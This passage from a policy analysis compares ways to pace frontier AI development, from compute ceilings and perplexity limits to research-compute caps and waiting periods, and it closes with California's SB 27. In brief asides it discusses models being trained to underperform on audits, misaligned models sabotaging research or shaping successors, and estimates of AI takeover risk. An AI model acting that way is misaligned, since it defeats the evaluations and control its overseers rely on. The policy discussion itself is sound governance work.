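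He thinks that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In his September essay, he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Leicht (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and later resume from a worse position, but is more open to choosing how fast development proceeds.

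Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but go as slowly as possible without losing.

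Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is therefore a good objection to a long national pause but a weak one to a verified international ceiling that also binds China. It is also a weaker objection to a short national pause. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei himself says the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

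The deeper disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. If one or two years are enough, as Amodei hopes, a slowdown no longer than the American lead might almost suffice, and a treaty lasting decades would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. If it takes many years, as Lifland forecasts, only an international agreement offers enough time. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's forecast is also a judgement that nobody can yet test.

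### Who controls the number

A numerical limit leaves officials little room for favoritism when they enforce it. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over vague wording. A 1974 treaty, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

AI Futures Project argues that a government can't easily use rules on how companies divide their compute to punish a company it dislikes, because the rules apply equally to every frontier company. An official could take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could check for this by comparing the records with the rule. If an official instead judges how risky a company is, nobody can prove that the judgement was biased. The argument is even stronger for a limit on total training compute, because inspectors don't have to decide whether each piece of work counts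 as safety research.

A government could choose a compute limit that only one particular company was about to exceed. Even a limit that applies equally to every company can affect them differently. Under the MIRI draft, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5, while a new competitor could not lawfully train a model with anywhere near as much compute. Companies that are ahead therefore have a commercial interest in where the limit is set and when it takes effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

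The MIRI draft gives the decision to governments, at first mainly those of the United States and China. They may invite other countries to the Executive Council's debates, but those countries have no vote. Although its figures are precise, the draft leaves plenty of room for judgement. An official who wanted to favor a company could grant it an exemption or approve its smaller runs without changing the ceiling.

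Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse central control of chips and tracking of researchers. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a successful developer of superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon and think someone could control it. For other readers, the relevant comparison is with a milder law that needs fewer inspectors.

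A ceiling of 10^27 would require fewer exemptions than a lower one, because few projects would come near it. But courts and regulators would have to control dangerous models below that level, and so make many of the judgements that a lower ceiling avoids.

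## Other triggers for slowing or pausing, compared with training compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by AI Futures Project. Over the next five months, researchers, company leaders and a California state senator proposed several ways to pace development, most of which limit something other than the size of a training run.

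One reason to consider triggers other than training compute is that a company barred from starting one large run can use the same chips for smaller runs and experiments. OpenAI shifted computing power in a similar way in August, after it restricted work on its Astra model. The computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, and its other models took up about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

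### A cap on a capability index

A government could limit how capable a model may be, whatever its training compute. Auditors would run a fixed set of tests on each company's models, including unreleased ones, and combine the scores into one number such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A cap on a capability index would treat equally capable models alike. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 and forbidden Grok 3, although they score about the same on the index, whereas an index cap of 135 would have forbidden both. The cap would not need to be lowered as training methods improved, but the index would need harder tests over time, because a benchmark stops separating models once they all score near 100 per cent.

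The main objection, which applies to every capability trigger, is that nobody knows the score until there is a model to test. AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by limiting what companies do with a model. In one version of its proposal, a company could train a model that scored above the cap but could not use it to automate AI research. The government could also use the index to tighten other limits when scores rose too fast. Neither approach helps against a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

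An average over many skills can also hide a jump in one of them, so AI Futures Project suggests an index that focuses on risky abilities such as automating AI research. The index would include private benchmarks to make it harder to game. If a developer trained its models to do badly on the tests, AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually detect this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks.

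### A limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the average test loss per token, which is called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July letter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that developers use log-perplexity to compare their models and to set "common limits". No company would go below an agreed log-perplexity until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

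OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76, and would reach about 50 per cent at 0.70 to 0.68.

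OpenAI published results for 13 models tested on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would need 2.7 years to lower log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

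Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a trigger because it reflects better methods and data as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller runs and monitor it during training, so they could stop near the limit.

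Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 250 on a 1,000-character passage. If one company's software cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 330, their models have log-perplexities of 1.0 and 0.76, and the second appears far more advanced. Dividing by characters gives 0.25 for both, so an agreed unit solves the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also fairly easily prepare a shared set of test text.

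Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, the loss that remains however good a model becomes. If the floor is 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 achieves 38 per cent of the possible reduction. If it is 0.30, the same change achieves only 13 per cent. This makes it hard to say how large a gain in ability a given limit would prevent.

The most serious objection to a perplexity limit is that it applies only to pre-training. The reasoning training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would have been legal under any limit that allowed V3. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They reply that this gap makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, and that developers could add limits on post-training later.

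Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could game the measure. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens zero probability. Auditors would notice such crude manipulation, but they might struggle to tell subtler manipulation from an honest change in training method. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research to reduce the overhang of unused methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to exceed such a limit.

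### A cap on research compute

A research-compute cap limits what share of its chips a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean apply the cap to training, experiments, data generation and any internal use of AI that supports this work. The company may use its other chips to serve customers, run safeguards or study safety.

The cap depends on records of compute use that outsiders can trust. Under what Larsen and Dean call "verified compute allocation disclosures", a company logs the chip type and hours used for every job on its chips, classifies each job, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent, so it could earn more from its existing models while developing new ones more slowly.

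Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15 per cent of a company's compute would cause a delay of a year, and simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. A company that goes from 64 to 15 per cent cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute will return to the old amount after about a year. Larsen and Dean think the delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

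The cap does not forbid training any particular model. With 15 per cent of the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could match Grok 4's training compute in about 55 days at 40 per cent utilisation. It would have no compute left for other capabilities research during that time, whereas a limit on training compute would not restrict experiments.

Setting the cap at zero per cent would pause training. AI Futures Project's first option is for the American government to require companies to use all their compute to serve customers until the government has better rules ready. The government would not have to guess how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and the rule would stop training runs as small as R1's as well as those as large as Grok 4's. AI Futures Project thinks this would need almost no preparation. Researchers could still find more efficient ways to run existing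 models, and companies might generate data for later training.

Any cap above zero faces the objection that safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Under AI Futures Project's August proposal, companies would devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and 25 per cent to safety research. To address the objection, they would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, so a company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

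But publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their best methods if they had to reveal them. AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, allow auditors to approve exceptions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

A waiting period delays a company's use of a new model to develop its successor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, among five principles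 for legislation.

AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait of about nine months. Earlier estimates of growth in compute and methods together imply that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 14-day-old model trails the newest one by a factor of only 1.1 in effective compute, or less than half a point on Epoch AI's index. After nine months, the gap is almost eightfold, or about 8 points.

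The same wait has more effect when progress is faster. If AI improved ten times as quickly, 14 days would correspond to a factor of 2.8. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development therefore have little reason to oppose the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The wait also gives the public a chance to use a model before the company relies on it internally, and delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor.

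A fourteen-day wait is too short to slow research much at today's pace, but Amodei presents it only as a small first step. A longer wait would still let human researchers and older models continue their work, and it wouldn't limit the size of the next training run. Auditors would also have to judge which uses count as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, though exceptions for testing and safety work would make it harder.

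### A maximum level of assessed risk

All these quantities are proxies for danger, and a government could instead ask assessors to estimate the danger directly. Under AI Futures Project's fourth option, several independent groups with employee-level access would estimate the risk from a company's planned work over a coming period. The government would combine the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid operations whose combined risk estimate exceeded a threshold.

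AI Futures Project's example is a threshold of roughly 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. It supposes that an unrestrained transition from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent risk of r per month for m months, the total risk would be:

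**1 − (1 − r)^(3m)**

If r is 1 per cent, the total reaches 40 per cent after 17 months. AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

Under a risk limit, a company could earn permission to continue by taking precautions that a compute ceiling does not measure, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaved, improving its monitoring, or choosing a less efficient design that people could understand better. A safe project could also go ahead regardless of its size.

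An assessor's estimate rests on judgement, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. Competent assessors may disagree by a factor of ten. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could press for high ones. AI Futures Project replies that giving assessors employee-level access and averaging several assessments would help. It still considers a well-run version of this trigger the best option, but says it needs more preparation than the others and could go badly wrong if the assessors were weak.

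### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded group would need to build a gravely dangerous AI, starting from the models and chips that an agreement allows. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from enough material for a bomb, so other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond.

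For AI, the agreement would have to limit chips as well as models. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. A site with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s could train it in 26 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A training ceiling that left the site intact would therefore provide less than a month of breakout time. To extend that to two years, governments would have to limit each owner to about 40,000 H100s, assuming owners could not combine their chips.

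That calculation leaves out improvements in methods. If methods improved threefold a year and the group could apply each improvement during training, the two years would shrink to about 13 months. Stronger existing models would shorten it further by helping with the research. Governments could respond by allowing fewer chips or requiring companies to delete the weights of their strongest models.

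The objection is that nobody knows how much work separates today's models from a dangerous one, whereas inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and know how much a bomb requires. One response is to allow a wide margin. One version of the proposal aims for two to three years in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. A margin that wide might already require governments to withdraw models that people use, which the MIRI draft avoids.

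### The triggers side by side

| Trigger | Known before training | Checkable by outsiders | Close to the risk | Hard to game | Quick to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | Yes | Large runs yes, small ones with difficulty | No | Fairly, but better methods weaken it | In one country yes, by treaty no |
| Capability index | No | With access to unreleased models | Fairly | Only with skilled auditors | Fairly |
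| Perplexity limit | Roughly, from small runs | With shared test text and access | More than compute | Only with skilled auditors | Fairly |
| Research-compute cap | Yes | With complete records of chip use | No | Partly, since kinds of research overlap | Fairly |
| Waiting period | Yes | By monitoring internal use | Partly | Partly, since uses are hard to classify | As a voluntary step, yes |
| Maximum assessed risk | Roughly, by judgement | Assessors may disagree | Yes | No | No |
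| Breakout time | Roughly, by judgement | Chips yes, remaining distance no | Fairly | Partly | No |

A training ceiling does well on the first two tests, but so does a research-compute cap, which also covers the experiments that a ceiling misses. The ceiling is easier to define, because an inspector only needs to know which operations belong to a training run, while an auditor enforcing a research cap must also determine the purpose of thousands of computing jobs. The ceiling also sets a definite stopping point for new models. A cap on a company's research share or a waiting period lets capabilities keep rising, though more slowly, so neither would satisfy someone who believes that a certain level of AI must never exist.

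Other triggers still require knowing what companies do with their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every proposal short of switching the chips off depends on verified accounts of how companies allocate compute. A waiting period, for instance, does little unless auditors can confirm that the company isn't using the new model for research on any of its machines. Even a rule that requires only safeguards needs a way to stop training at companies that lack them.

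Lifland also distinguishes conditional from unconditional limits. A 10 per cent research cap that applies throughout is unconditional, while a risk ceiling restricts a company only when assessors consider its work too dangerous. An unconditional limit is simpler to enforce but slows safe and unsafe projects alike. A compute ceiling is mostly unconditional, though the MIRI draft exempts certain kinds of work.

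The triggers can also be combined. AI Futures Project would begin with a temporary pause, move to either research-compute limits or a waiting period, and introduce a risk ceiling once assessors were ready. Such a system could still use training compute to decide which companies and models the rules cover, as a California bill does.

### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that legislators will consider it in the session that begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Another bill introduced the same day would impose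 a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

SB 27 combines a research-compute cap with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. Training compute determines what they cover, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A "very large frontier developer" has trained at least one such model and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months.

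Such a developer could use no more than a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research. It would also have to wait after last changing a frontier model's weights before using the model to automate that research. During the wait, it could still train and test the model, use it for safety and security work, and offer it to customers. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

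The 10^25 FLOP figure is therefore a screening threshold, and a developer may train far above it. It is a tenth of the figure in California's existing law, SB 53, so it would cover Claude models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which SB 53's definition excludes.

Under the bill, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum of safety research from July 2027. Developers would publish monthly reports on their compute use and their models' capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but would not have endorsed it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Some people at OpenAI also support it, though one who likes other provisions worries about limiting compute by percentage.

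The main criticism comes from Lifland and colleagues, who advised Secure AI Project on the bill and want it to pass. They warn that companies could do their research with models trained below 10^25 FLOP, which would be exempt from the waiting period. As methods improve, a new model just under the threshold could be better than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows.

How soon this would matter depends on the length of the wait and the rate of progress. Suppose the legislature chose a six-month wait. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, the new model would match one trained with 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and if it falls 60-fold, Scher's highest estimate, one trained with 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

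A company would therefore still lose something by switching to a small model if its six-month-old models used several times 10^26 FLOP, but it might lose nothing if its best models used only a few times 10^25. Lifland and colleagues believe that progress is probably already fast enough to make a wait of several months ineffective. The middle estimates support this for the smaller frontier models, but with a six-month wait, even the highest estimate is too low for the largest ones. A longer wait would make the problem worse, because a new small model would then compete with older large ones.

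The exemption could weaken the research cap as well. The $1 billion test counts spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that did most of its research with smaller models might fall outside the definition of a very large developer. If the cap also ignored work with small models, the company could use unlimited compute on that work and then apply what it learned to its next large model.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The bill could still spare universities and start-ups, because few of them spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A capability score could also replace the compute figure in the waiting-period rule. Regulators usually prefer compute because they need a number before training begins, but this waiting period begins after the weights stop changing, when auditors can test the model.

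Even without the exemption, Lifland and colleagues fear that the bill would come too late. One member of their group has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, a month after the limits would start, and the others' medians fall later that year. They call it "quite optimistic" to estimate that the bill could achieve a delay of about a year. The state would also have little means of checking compliance at first, because independent verification of the monthly reports would not become compulsory until October 2028, 18 months after the research cap took effect.
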